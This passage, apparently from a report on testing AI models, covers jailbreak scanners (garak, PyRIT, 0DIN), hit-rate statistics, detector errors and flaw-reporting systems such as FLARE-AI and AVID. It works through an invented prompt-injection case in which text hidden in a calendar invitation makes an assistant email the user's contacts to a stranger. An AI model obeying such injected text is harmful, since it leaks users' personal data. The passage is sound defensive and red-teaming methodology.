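Suppose a probe gets three hits in 100 attempts. The hit rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 8.5% by the Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions. If the next version of the model gives six hits in 100, the apparent doubling could easily be chance. A tester would need about 750 attempts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 3% to 6%.

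garak uses a different method, the bootstrap, which draws new samples at random from the results and measures how much the rate varies between them. For three hits in 100, a plain bootstrap gives about 0% to 7%. It works badly when there are no hits at all, because every new sample then has no hits either and the interval shrinks to zero. Yet a jailbreak that works 3% of the time will produce a clean run of 100 attempts about once in twenty.

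These calculations also assume that the attempts are independent, which they usually aren't. At garak's default setting, 100 attempts are 20 prompts sent five times each. The three hits may come from three prompts that each worked once, or from one prompt that worked three times. To separate the two cases, garak reports a second measure called hit@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts with the same prompt succeeds. For a prompt with *n* replies, of which *c* were hits, the formula is:

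hit@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* replies from *n*. With one hit in five replies, hit@1 is 20%, hit@2 is 40% and hit@5 is 100%. garak averages the result over all prompts. In the illustration, hit@5 is 15% if the hits came from three prompts and 5% if they came from one. The ordinary hit rate is 3% in both cases.

garak's developers argue that the ordinary rate understates the risk, because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. That is right for a model the attacker runs at home. It is less clear for a service that suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests, where the success rate of the first attempts matters more.

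garak also compares the target with a set of recent models from several providers. The result is a Z-score, which counts how many standard deviations the target is above or below the average. garak's *Calibration* warns that a model can have an excellent Z-score and still do badly. If most recent models fail a probe 80% of the time, one that fails 60% of the time looks good by comparison.

### PyRIT, Giskard and Inspect AI

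garak mostly sends prompts that somebody wrote in advance. Microsoft's PyRIT more often has a second model write the attacks. It can also hold a conversation with the target and adjust its approach after each reply until it succeeds or reaches a limit. It scores replies as true or false or on a scale, and stores every prompt and score in a database, according to *AuditKIT* (2026). PyRIT is very flexible, but *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) points out that its users must know which attacks suit a target and how to combine them.

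Giskard tailors its tests to the application. The user describes what the application is for, one model turns the description into a list of requirements, and another writes prompts designed to make the application violate those requirements. Giskard also covers older kinds of machine learning model and can export its findings as AVID reports.

Inspect AI, from the UK's AI Security Institute, is a general framework for evaluating models, including their safeguards. Users supply the tasks and scoring rules.

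In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024), Brokman, Hofman and colleagues at Fujitsu compare scanners and find that garak is the better choice for teams that want a broad set of ready-made tests, and PyRIT for teams that want to build their own.

### From a person's finding to a probe

People discovered many of the attacks in a scanner's library. Staff at Mozilla's 0DIN check each submission, classify the technique and, where suitable, turn it into a probe. A scanner can then run the probe against any model, including models built after the contributor found the flaw. 0DIN also accepts probes directly from researchers and credits them.

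In March 2026 0DIN released its scanner as open-source software. The scanner is built on garak and adds a graphical interface, scheduled scans and charts of how hit rates change over time. It shipped with 179 community probes in 35 families, which come from garak's community library, according to 0DIN's documentation. 0DIN said in the announcement that every probe in its own library started as a real finding by a researcher, which is easy to misread as describing those 179.

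The bounty programme contributed six more, as Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* explains. Only customers of the paid edition get the nearly 500 probes for findings Mozilla has not yet disclosed. Users of the free scanner therefore get mostly garak's tests in a more convenient form, and few tests for the newest findings.

*JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) calls the six "n-day probes", meaning the embargo on the underlying findings has ended. They also run in ordinary garak and in PyRIT, where testers can score the replies with 0DIN's Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF).

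The main benefit of this loop is regression testing. Software engineers keep a test for every bug they fix and run it after each change, in case the bug returns. This matters even more for models, because retraining can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. Results from one model also don't predict the next one's well. Even models with the same training can have different weaknesses, as the title of *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) states. Repeating the tests is cheap. One full garak scan in a study described below cost less than $15 in model fees.

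0DIN publishes scorecards from such repeated scans. Its probes succeeded in 5.47% of 390,849 attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 and in 14.63% of 560,103 attempts on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company. With so many attempts, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but part of it may come from differences in the mix of probes each model faced.

Probes lose value once they are public. A developer can train its next model to refuse a published prompt, and the hit rate will fall even if the model is just as easy to attack with different wording. This can also happen unintentionally, because published prompts may end up in training data.

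garak's overall score offers some indirect evidence that old tests become too easy. According to garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation*, the same target will most likely get a worse score from a newer version of garak. The probable reason is that newer probes and detectors catch failures that older ones missed. A good result on an old version may therefore flatter the model, and the developers advise users to compare only scores from the same version with the same settings.

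That advice is awkward for anyone who wants both fresh probes and a chart of progress over time. If 0DIN adds 20 strong probes in May, a customer's hit rate could rise that month even though the customer's model hasn't changed. A tester needs a fixed set of probes to measure the trend and a changing set to look for new weaknesses, and should not average their results together.

Unpublished probes can also help show whether a model has merely learned the public ones. A model that resists nearly all the public prompts in a family but often fails on unpublished prompts of the same kind has probably learned particular wordings. 0DIN's paid library could only partly serve this purpose, because 0DIN reports its findings privately to the makers of affected models, who may train on them before anyone else sees them.

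Scanners also don't replace the people whose findings become their tests. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that, for some models, human expertise raised the number of universal jailbreaks found about tenfold over low-effort automated search.

### What detector errors do to the count

The discussion so far has assumed that the detectors are accurate. Suppose instead that a detector catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If it is run on 10,000 outputs, of which 1% are harmful, it catches 90 of the 100 harmful outputs but also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 585 entries in the hit log, about 15%, are correct. The scanner reports a hit rate of 5.85% for a model whose true rate is 1%.

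A tester who knows both error rates can correct the result:

true rate = (reported rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

Here that is (5.85% − 5%) / (90% − 5%), or 1%. But if the detector actually flags 4% of harmless outputs instead of 5%, the same reported rate implies a true rate of about 2.2%, more than twice as high. garak's confidence intervals account for detector errors when measurements of them are available. Otherwise, its intervals are calculated as if the detector were perfect.

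False positives matter for the Claude Opus 4.6 scorecard, where the hit rate was 5.47%. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless replies would produce nearly all of those hits. 0DIN's detectors may well be more accurate than that, but running hundreds of thousands of attempts does not reduce this kind of error.

garak's developers do test their detectors against replies that people and models have labelled. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* gives an example file covering 38 of them. It ranks detectors by F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of real failures that the detector catches):

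F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The detector in the illustration has a precision of 15% and a recall of 90%, so its F1 is about 0.26, which garak classes as "poor". On a test set in which half the outputs are harmful, the same detector would have a precision of 95% and an F1 of 0.92, which is "excellent". So a good F1 is reassuring only if failures are about as common in the scan as in the test set.

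### How accurate the detectors are

Brokman and colleagues made the first hands-on comparison of scanners, using versions of garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval from the second half of 2024. They ran about 5,000 prompts against four models and labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand. In the worst case, a scanner misjudged 37% of attacks.

Some detectors made simple mistakes. One treated any reply containing the word "unethical" as a refusal, even when the reply stated that the model would help. Another missed a successful jailbreak because the reply lacked an expected colon. Judge models also made mistakes. One identified harmful information in a reply but still counted the reply as safe because another part of it was a refusal.

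In *When Scanners Lie*, a later study from the same company, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) ran 25 of garak's attack categories against three models and collected about 23,000 pairs of prompts and replies. They scored each pair twice, once with garak's default detectors and once with Grok 4.1 as a judge. The two disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of replies in six categories.

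To find out which was right, the researchers had another model, GPT-5.2, check the replies in those 22 categories. The default detectors agreed with it 72% of the time and Grok 89% of the time, but the figures varied enormously between categories:

| What the probe tests (garak's name) | Default detectors | Grok 4.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation (Misleading) | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| Malicious code (MalwareGen) | 20.7% | 95.3% |
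| Harmful questions (Do Not Answer) | 74.3% | 97.3% |
| Hallucination (Snowball) | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| Data leakage (Leak Replay) | 88.0% | 79.0% |

The misinformation detector was 2% accurate, so reversing all its answers would have made it 98% accurate. Ordinary mistakes on hard cases would not produce such a result, so the detector and the checking model probably used different definitions of failure. In four categories, including data leakage, the default detectors did better than Grok. Matching text is a sensible way to check whether a model has reproduced a known passage.

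Using Grok for every category added $5.25 to the cost of a scan. Erez and colleagues got slightly better accuracy, 89.9%, by replacing the default detectors in only 17 categories. However, their accuracy figures depend on GPT-5.2's judgments, and the evidence that those judgments were right is modest. GPT-5.2 agreed with one person, the study's first author, on 93% of 200 replies.

A judge model isn't necessarily an improvement, either. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared automated judges with human majority votes on 596 replies. A classifier trained for the task caught 97.4% of the harmful replies (its recall), and 83.5% of the replies it flagged were harmful (its precision). Three general-purpose models had a precision between 81% and 94%, but their recall ranged from 6% to 65%. For every 100 replies that people considered harmful, the classifier would flag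 about 117 replies, including false positives, and the judge with the lowest recall would flag six or seven. A developer could therefore make a model look many times safer just by changing the judge. Gao recommends that anyone who publishes a hit rate also publish the judge's precision and recall on a sample that people have labelled.

Even people don't always agree on whether a reply is harmful. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters labelled 240 replies and resolved their disagreements. They judged only 132 clearly safe or clearly harmful, and the rest ambiguous or partial. On the clear replies, GPT-4o matched the human label 103 times and Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, 102 times, both just under 80%. These figures are worse than a typical scan would give, because the researchers chose many replies on which automated judges disagreed. A detector that must answer yes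 or no will still count each ambiguous reply as a hit or a pass, and neither is really correct.

Detectors also become less reliable over time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges become less accurate when the replies come from jailbreak attacks or from unfamiliar models. Scanner users have both problems, because they run jailbreaks against models released after the judge was tested.

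### When scanners disagree

Different scanners give very different results for the same model. When Brokman and colleagues tested GPT-4o with jailbreak prompts, the attack success rate was 55% with garak, 49% with CyberSecEval, 9% with PyRIT and 8% with Giskard. Detector errors explain only part of this. The scanners also sent different prompts, so the rates don't measure the same thing. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that many published comparisons of attack success rates have this problem, and that conclusions about which system is safer often don't follow from the numbers.

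*GreyZone* (2026) compared four attack tools by running each against AI agents in 46 scenarios, three times per scenario, for a total of 138 runs per tool. PyRIT, Dreadnode and Promptfoo each succeeded 35 times, and DeepTeam succeeded 29 times. Ranking the top three would mean little, because PyRIT beat Dreadnode in two of the three rounds and lost in the third. Even the top tools succeeded in only about a quarter of their runs, and a user who ran one of them once could easily miss a weakness that the same tool would find in another run.

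The largest counts of disagreement come from scanners that inspect add-ons for AI agents. These add-ons, or "skills", are packages of instructions and code that a user installs to give an agent new abilities. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compared three scanners on about 67,000 of them. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 add-ons, but all three agreed on only 468, and 82% of the flagged add-ons had a warning from just one scanner. *After the Party* (2026) found that three scanners disagreed on 23,702 add-ons in another set of 61,990. The scanner that used a language model caught the most problems, but only 61% of those in the study's reference standard.

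Some of this disagreement is reasonable. VirusTotal runs antivirus engines that look for known malware in the code, while other scanners look for suspicious instructions or risky permissions. An add-on can pass the first test and fail the second without either scanner being wrong. The disagreement becomes a problem when a marketplace reduces the results to a single "safe" badge.

### Why findings in software are easier to confirm

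Software scanners also raise false alarms, but they can often check a finding by causing an effect they can detect. ZAP, a free website scanner, tests whether an outsider can run code on a server. ZAP's *Active Scan Rules* describes how it sends the server an instruction to print a certain token, then looks for that token in the response. If the token appears, the server has very probably carried out the instruction, and nobody has to judge the tone or meaning of the reply.

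The results of scanners that only read code can be easy to check too, if the fault is clearly defined. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) tested one such scanner on the programs that connect AI agents to outside tools and data. A rater used written rules for what counted as a fault to check 294 of the scanner's findings and 120 files in which it had found nothing. Only two of those 120 files contained a real problem, although this relies on one rater's judgement.

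For some failures of AI systems, a check can be as firm as ZAP's. One scenario in *GreyZone* gave an application three facts to protect and credited the attack for each fact the application disclosed. A tester can check a prompt injection the same way by putting a made-up password in a test mailbox and seeing whether the assistant sends it out. For attacks on agents, this kind of check is better than a detector that reads the reply, because the result doesn't depend on how the assistant words its message.

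It doesn't work for a jailbreak that produces dangerous instructions, because nobody can safely follow them to see whether they are correct. A detector can recognise that a reply looks like an answer, but only an expert in the subject can tell whether the answer is correct and useful.

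## Writing the report, sending it and recording it

Once a person or a scanner has found a flaw, someone has to describe it well enough for the developer to reproduce it, and the description has to reach everyone who may need to fix something. Software researchers have long-established practices for both tasks, but AI researchers mostly don't, and the forms they have to fill in vary widely.

### What a usable report contains

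Take an invented case. A tester finds that when an AI assistant summarises a calendar invitation, text hidden in the invitation can make it email the user's contact list to a stranger. She tries this 40 times on each of three companies' assistants, using test accounts and made-up contacts. It works 26 times on the first, 9 times on the second and 3 times on the third. A good report to the second company would contain roughly this:

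| Item | In this report | Why the company's staff need it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Model name, version shown in the app, date and time of each test | To test the same model, which may have changed since |
| Access route | The company's phone app | To know which filters and other software surrounded the model |
| Settings | Calendar and email tools on, memory off | To recreate the conditions |
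| Inputs and outputs | The invitation, full transcripts, the emails that went out | To confirm the failure and look for its cause |
| Attempts and successes | 9 of 40, where success means that the email left the account | To decide how often to try before giving up |
| Policy violated | The company's rule that the assistant must get permission before sharing personal data | To decide whether this is a flaw at all |
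| Who is affected | Anyone who accepts invitations from strangers | To judge urgency and pick the right team |
| Public or not | Unpublished; two other companies told the same day | To decide how fast to act |

A model's name is not enough to identify what a reporter tested. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they sell one model through many products. Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people reach it through Anthropic's website, its programming interface (API) or another company's product. Yet most reporting forms had a field only for the model's name, or left the other details to a free-text box. Several developers also wanted a better way to identify the session, so they could find the conversation in their logs. Some needed the reporter's country because of legal duties such as those under the EU's Digital Services Act.

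The tester should give each company its own success count. A checker at the second company who tries the attack ten times has about a 92% chance of seeing it work at least once (1 − 0.775¹⁰). At the third company the chance is only 54%, and reaching 95% would take 39 attempts. If the report gave only the combined figure of 38 successes in 120 attempts, staff at the third company would probably stop too early.

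She should also separate what she saw from what she thinks caused it. Academic researchers who reviewed an early version of FLARE-AI pointed out that someone testing a closed model usually can't tell whether the training data, user feedback or the system prompt caused the behavior. They also wanted separate ratings for harm to one person and harm to society. For example, a model that flatters its users may do little damage to any one of them but a lot across millions.

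The last row of the table, whether the flaw is already public or soon will be, is easy to forget. People who receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know this to decide what to deal with first. If the method is already on social media, attackers can use it while the report waits in a queue. Of the 12 reporting systems in the survey, only CERT/CC's and Google's collected this information.

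### Twelve systems and their forms

That survey, part of the 2026 paper on FLARE-AI, covered developers' forms, security coordinators and public databases. The researchers looked at most of the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, so some may have changed since. An OpenAI form on the bounty platform Bugcrowd had the fewest fields, with 7. The form for ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the non-profit MITRE, had the most, with 53. Three systems let the reporter stay anonymous, nine had a route to public disclosure, and eight had some process for coordinating with other organisations.

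| System | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports | Coordinates with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | 4 | 7 | No | Yes |
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes |
| Google (AI programme) | 8–9 | 10–12 | No | Yes |
| 0DIN | 9 | 10 | No | Yes |
| AVID | 6 | 13–19 | No | No |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | No | Yes |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | Yes | Yes |

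A "yes" in the last column means that the organisation has a process for sharing reports, but doesn't show that it shares them. The survey counts three developers' programmes among the eight, although it found little sign of developers passing reports to competitors.

A reporting form with more fields doesn't always collect more information. OpenAI's 7 fields covered 11 of the kinds of information on the researchers' checklist, while the 19 fields of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms reported in the news, covered 9. FLARE-AI covered the most, 22, but its designers wrote the checklist.

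Suppose the three assistants in the invented case belong to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The tester has to fill in 17 or 18 required fields across three forms, or up to 39 fields if she includes the optional ones. She can stay anonymous with Anthropic but not with the other two. If OpenAI's assistant is the one that failed 9 times in 40, her report falls below the 50% threshold of OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, though she would still want OpenAI to know about the failures.

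Because the flaw affects more than one company, she also reports it to CERT/CC, whose *Vulnerability Reporting Form* has at least 13 more fields. The form accepts a pseudonym and has a box for comments that CERT/CC will keep private, but CERT/CC will share her contact details with the makers unless she objects. According to CERT/CC's *Case Handling*, she then gets a tracking number by email, and her report stays "pending" while the coordinators decide whether to take the case. They may ask her questions first. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* warns that anonymity limits how far a reporter can take part in discussing the case.

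Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filling in the forms to report one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. An unpaid contributor may well send one report and stop, or post the flaw on social media.

### One report for many recipients

In 2025 Longpre and Appel proposed a standard report and a "Disclosure Coordination Center" that would pass it to everyone affected. FLARE-AI, which Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released on 1 July 2026, provides the standard report and routes it, but leaves recipients to check it.

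The form starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves real or synthetic child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine whether the report is classed as a real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard, and which fields appear next, so the tester doesn't have to settle arguments about definitions before she starts. For the calendar flaw, she answers no, yes and no, and gets the fields for a vulnerability.

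If the answer to the third question is "yes", FLARE-AI stops the normal process and directs the person to the proper authorities. Merely possessing such material is a crime in many places, so a researcher who attaches it as evidence and a company that receives it could both be breaking the law. Of the 12 systems in the survey, only the AI Incident Database gave any guidance on this. Child safety experts had suggested a second track, in which the evidence would go to a body such as the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and a report naming the model but containing no illegal material would go through FLARE-AI. Longpre and colleagues chose to block these reports entirely, which is legally safer but means the developer won't learn about the problem through FLARE-AI.

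Only six fields are compulsory: the reporter (whose contact details are optional), the system, the class of flaw, a description, the impact and the time. Reporters can fill in up to 30. The design was a compromise between researchers, who warned that a long form would put people off, and recipients, who wanted as much detail as possible. Once the tester has chosen the three assistants, the form displays links to the companies' policies, which helps her name the rule that each assistant broke. The designers changed the label on that field from "policy violations" to "potential policy violations" because the first version sounded as if the reporter was confessing.

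Her finished report is a file in JSON-LD, a text format that labels each piece of information so that other programs can read it. A recipient's software can convert the file to its own layout without anyone retyping it. But people can still fill in the fields incorrectly. Longpre and colleagues include a sample report about a researcher who extracted part of the weights of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage. The description names both models, but the field for the affected system contains GPT-3.5-Turbo. The sample is also marked as having caused real-world harm, although the researcher found the flaw by testing. Software that sorts or counts reports would use the fields and ignore the description, so mistakes like these would make the statistics wrong.

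In the last step, the tester chooses who receives the report. FLARE-AI preselects developers, coordinators and databases that match her answers, and she can remove any of them. She would probably remove the public databases until the embargo ends. FLARE-AI does not store the report centrally, so she stays in control of it and there is no central collection of unfixed flaws to steal.

Filling in all 30 fields once is somewhat less work than filling in up to 39 across the three companies' forms. The advantage is much clearer when CERT/CC and AVID are added, because the separate forms then have as many as 87 fields. But the single report has to include three success rates, and some researchers who tried the form were unsure how to enter a flaw that affects several models. Each company would also learn from the shared report that its rivals have the same weakness. That is useful for fixing the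 problem, but the tester should know that she is disclosing it.

### What FLARE-AI can deliver so far

The conference paper describes FLARE-AI as already sending reports to dozens of organisations. In the launch announcement, however, Zhu and colleagues said that the demo delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them, and produced a file and a list of addresses for the rest. They do not appear to have announced any wider delivery since July. The clearest confirmation from a recipient comes from Carnegie Mellon University, which reported that FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, CERT/CC's case management system. Our tester could therefore expect her report to reach CERT/CC, but she should send the file to the three companies herself unless the site confirms delivery. If a company accepts reports only through its own form, she will have to fill that in too.

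CISA, which sponsors CERT/CC's reporting service, VINCE, launched its own platform, VINCE-NT, in September 2026. CERT/CC tells reporters that after 17 November all vulnerability reports to CISA must go through the new platform. CERT/CC can still look at reports sent through VINCE, but VINCE-NT is the better choice for anyone who wants CISA to act.

Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads people to report more flaws or helps companies fix them faster. Its designers list both as future research. So far, their evidence is feedback from 49 experts at 32 organisations, whom they consulted between June and August 2025. Nine worked for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Some security researchers used prototypes to report real flaws they had found earlier. These sessions improved the form, but they can't show whether a busy researcher will use it without an invitation.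 The experts came mainly from North America and Europe, and none worked for a Chinese developer, although flaws also carry over to Chinese models. FLARE-AI also doesn't prepare reports in the format that a regulator such as the EU AI Office requires.

A successful reporting scheme could attract more reports than recipients can handle. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, thinks FLARE-AI could be useful but told Knight (2026), in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*, that such schemes have to cope with floods of reports, many of them not serious, and need credible organisations behind them. If a report that took a few minutes to write goes to ten recipients and each spends three hours on it, triage takes thirty hours in total. Open-source projects already have this problem. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data transfer program that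 runs on billions of devices, closed its bug bounty in February 2026 after a run of AI-written reports about bugs that didn't exist. The reports have since improved greatly, but Stenberg (2026), *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, describes the newer ones as "easy to generate, hard to process", with each taking hours to days to assess.

A central office could check each report once for everybody. A bill that three members of the US House of Representatives introduced in June 2026 would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards for reporting AI flaws and run a central database of them, according to Knight. Members of the FLARE-AI group advised on the bill. The institute would also provide some of the authority that Chowdhury thinks such schemes need, provided it had enough staff to read the reports.

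### Where scans and human reports meet

For now the nearest thing to a shared public record is AVID. It began with 13 vulnerabilities and 5 reports, as Majumdar, in *Introducing AVID v0.1*, recounts. The two kinds of record still form the database's structure. AVID's *Database* defines a report as one concrete occurrence of a failure, with evidence, and a vulnerability as a failure that recurs. It also divides reports into four types, in order of how much quantitative evidence they contain:

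- An **issue** is a qualitative finding from one sample or a handful.
- An **advisory** is a qualitative finding from several incidents.
- A **measurement** includes data and a metric.
- A **detection** is a measurement that passes a threshold or a statistical test.

The 277 reports that AVID added in March 2026 came from varied sources. Majumdar lists CVEs in AI tools, from a security digest by the company Mileva; results from garak, Inspect AI and 0DIN; CVEs in OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents; and failures reported by companies such as Wiz and Mindgard. The first 253 numbers on the 2026 list include 58 CVEs in AI tools, 66 items from 0DIN, 34 OpenClaw CVEs and 88 garak results. AVID makes a separate record for every probe, so all 88 garak results concern one model, Kimi K2 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

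Most of these records began as something else, and AVID converts them with software called connectors. One connector imports MITRE's ATLAS case studies, and another imports CVE entries from the US government's vulnerability database. To convert a garak scan, the user runs a second command on the scan's log. garak then groups the results by probe and calculates an average pass percentage, according to its *report (AVID)*. The category comes from tags that the developers attached to the probe when they wrote it, according to AVID's guide to *garak*. Derczynski, Anderson and Majumdar introduced the conversion in *AVID Announces Integration with garak, a Vulnerability Scanner for LLMs*. At that time, it produced a draft that a person still had to submit through AVID's form.

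A finished record can contain little useful detail. AVID (2026) has one for a jailbreak probe that garak ran on rnj-1-instruct, a model from Essential AI. It names the developer, the company hosting the model, the detector and a category, and gives a result of 95 out of 256, or 37.1%. According to the sentence above the table, the figures count failures, but the column containing the 95 is headed "Passed", so the model failed either 37% or 63% of the time. The higher figure is more likely because garak's conversion works with pass percentages, but the record should make this clear. It also describes the probe as evaluating "the performance of the DAN model", although DAN is a family of jailbreak prompts. It includes no prompts or replies, and the credits field is blank. Of the items in the table at the start of this section, it has the model's name, the host and the count, but little else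 that would help a developer reproduce the failure.

AVID's newest tool drafts a report from a web page. The user supplies a link to, say, a blog post about a flaw, and an AI agent reads the page and fills in the report's fields. Majumdar built it because almost all of AVID's early contributors disliked the long form. It should work well for findings that somebody has already published in detail, but it can't help with private ones. If the page omits the model's version or the number of attempts, the draft should omit them too. A language model may supply plausible values instead, so someone who knows the case needs to compare the draft with the page.

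AVID also no longer requires everyone to use its own categories, which sorted every record under security, ethics or performance. Its new Taxonomy Library lets users apply several schemes to the same records, including CVSS scores, ATLAS techniques or a company's private list. This suits a field that hasn't agreed on its terms, and lets a security team and a policy team use the same evidence. But a record may carry labels from only one scheme. In AVID (2026), a record from 0DIN that covers models from several developers has 0DIN's social impact score and name for the technique but no AVID category, so a search under AVID's "security" heading could miss it.

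### Should a scan result count as a report?

AVID classes both the 0DIN record and the rnj-1-instruct record as a "measurement". The 0DIN record describes one technique that a person discovered and lists the models on which it worked. The rnj-1-instruct record gives one model's result on a probe that someone else had already written. If AVID ran its probes on a hundred more models, it would gain thousands of records without anyone finding a new way to make a model fail.

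There is a good case for keeping scanner findings and human reports together. CVE records don't depend on whether a person or a program found the bug, and a shared format lets a developer look up a technique and see how other models fared against it. Scans also cover models that no bounty hunter has tested, so treating their results as lesser evidence would lose information that nobody else is collecting.

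However, AVID entries can be less well confirmed than CVE entries. By the time a software bug has a CVE number, somebody has normally established that it exists, but a garak result can enter AVID without anyone having read a single reply. Even a result from garak's misinformation detector would qualify as a measurement, although Erez and colleagues found that the detector almost always disagreed with their checking model. AVID's ranking of report types makes this worse. If a tester shows once, with full transcripts, that an assistant emailed out a contact list, the report counts as an "issue", the lowest type, while an unread scan of 256 replies ranks two steps higher. For the calendar flaw, one email that reached a stranger's inbox is better evidence than a percentage from an untested detector.

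Whether a human or a machine produced a finding therefore matters less than whether anyone checked it. AVID could add a field recording how many replies a person had read and how many of the detector's verdicts were right. It could also store a scan as evidence attached to a known flaw, so that 88 probe results on Kimi K2 would not look like 88 discoveries. The database's two layers already allow many reports under one vulnerability, but as long as AVID adds no new vulnerabilities, the reports have nothing to group them. AVID's record counts mostly show which models people have scanned, rather than which models are least safe.

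## Checking a report: reproduction, duplicates and disputes

When the calendar report from the previous section arrives, the company knows only that a stranger believes its assistant misbehaved. Its staff have to settle whether the programme covers the problem, whether they can reproduce it, whether somebody has already reported it, whether it breaks one of the company's rules, and who has the final say. They usually check scope first, because it takes only minutes.

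Whether a report is in scope can depend on both the model and the topic. 0DIN excludes jailbreaks about illegal drugs on Claude but not on Google's Gemini models or OpenAI's GPT-5 family, so a single prompt that works on all of them could be in scope for two companies and out of scope for the third. The flaw must also affect the latest generation of the model, so a finding can go out of scope if a new generation without the flaw is released while the finder is still writing it up.

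### Reproducing a failure that comes and goes

A checker can confirm the invoice bug in one try. Suppose instead that a flaw appears in 20% of attempts. A checker who tries it five times will see nothing wrong about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). To bring that below 5% takes 14 tries, because 0.8¹³ is 5.5% and 0.8¹⁴ is 4.4%. For a flaw with success rate *p*, the number of tries needed is ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up:

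| True success rate | Chance that five tries all fail | Tries needed for a miss rate below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 20% | 33% | 14 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |

The checker knows only the success rate the reporter observed, which may differ from the true rate. If the reporter saw 4 successes in 20 attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 42%, and a flaw that works 8% of the time needs 36 tries for a 95% chance of at least one success. The reported rate is also likely to be too high, since people tend to write up a prompt just after it has worked. A reporter can avoid this by settling on the prompt first, then running a fresh batch of attempts and counting only those.

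It makes sense for the checker to fix the number of tries in advance, based on the low end of the range. Each try should begin in a new chat, because a model that has refused once may be more likely to refuse again in the same chat. The reply should give the count, the version and the date, for example "0 of 14 on Tuesday's version". The reporter can learn almost nothing from "could not reproduce", but with the count she can work out that a flaw that appears in 20% of tries would give 0 of 14 only about once in 23 times. So probably either the rate is lower than she thought or something differs between the two set-ups. Cattell and colleagues warn that updates and continuous training can change a model's behaviour from one day to the next, so the model itself may have changed.

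It is easier to confirm that an attack can work than to confirm how often it works. Some programmes need to confirm both, including OpenAI's, which has a 50% threshold for hijacked agents. If staff try each attack ten times, they will wrongly reject about 17% of attacks that truly succeed 60% of the time and wrongly accept about 37% of those that truly succeed 40% of the time. With 100 tries, both errors fall to around 2% or 3%. If an attack's success rate is near the threshold and staff reject it after ten tries, the reporter has good reason to ask for more tries.

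### Whether a jailbreak is new

Two reports of the invoice bug are duplicates if the same correction to the code fixes both. A jailbreak has no faulty line of code to compare, and anyone can reword it. A prompt of ten phrases, each with three possible wordings, has 59,049 versions, and a language model can easily write them all out. If the programme treats every wording as new, it will pay for the same idea thousands of times. But if it rejects every prompt that uses a general technique someone has already reported, it will also reject later reports of different and more dangerous uses of that technique.

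0DIN's public index lists 31 disclosures, and 28 of them have titles that differ only in the name of the tactic. 0DIN had to decide that each of those tactics was a separate finding rather than a duplicate, but the titles alone don't show how different the tactics are.

A better test might be the software rule, which asks whether one fix stops both. Staff could block the first jailbreak, run the second against the updated model and pay for it if it still works. The drawback is that the finder of the second would have to wait for the fix. But the rule would give developers a financial reason to fix the general weakness, since if they blocked only one wording, they would soon have to pay for another.

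Reporters can't check for duplicates themselves, whichever test a programme uses, because earlier reports are usually under embargo, so they have to trust the programme's account of who came first. 0DIN uses the timestamps in its own database to decide. Its staff try to validate each report within two weeks, during which the finder must keep the details confidential. If a complex report needs longer, they tell the finder early.

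0DIN's rule for duplicates depends on severity. For a low-severity finding, the first reporter gets 100% of the bounty, the second 50% and the third 20%. Anyone after that shares only the credit. With three reporters, a $500 bounty therefore costs 0DIN $850. 0DIN pays later reporters nothing if someone has already told the maker or published the flaw.

For flaws of medium severity and above, 0DIN splits a single bounty among everyone who reports the same flaw within seven days of the first submission. Two people who report a $2,500 flaw three days apart would get $1,250 each, and a third who reports it ten days after the first would get nothing. When the reports differ in quality, 0DIN splits the amount the weaker one deserves and adds a prorated sum for the stronger. If the weaker report merits $1,500, each finder gets $750 and whoever wrote the stronger one also gets the prorated sum, but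 the terms give no formula for calculating it.

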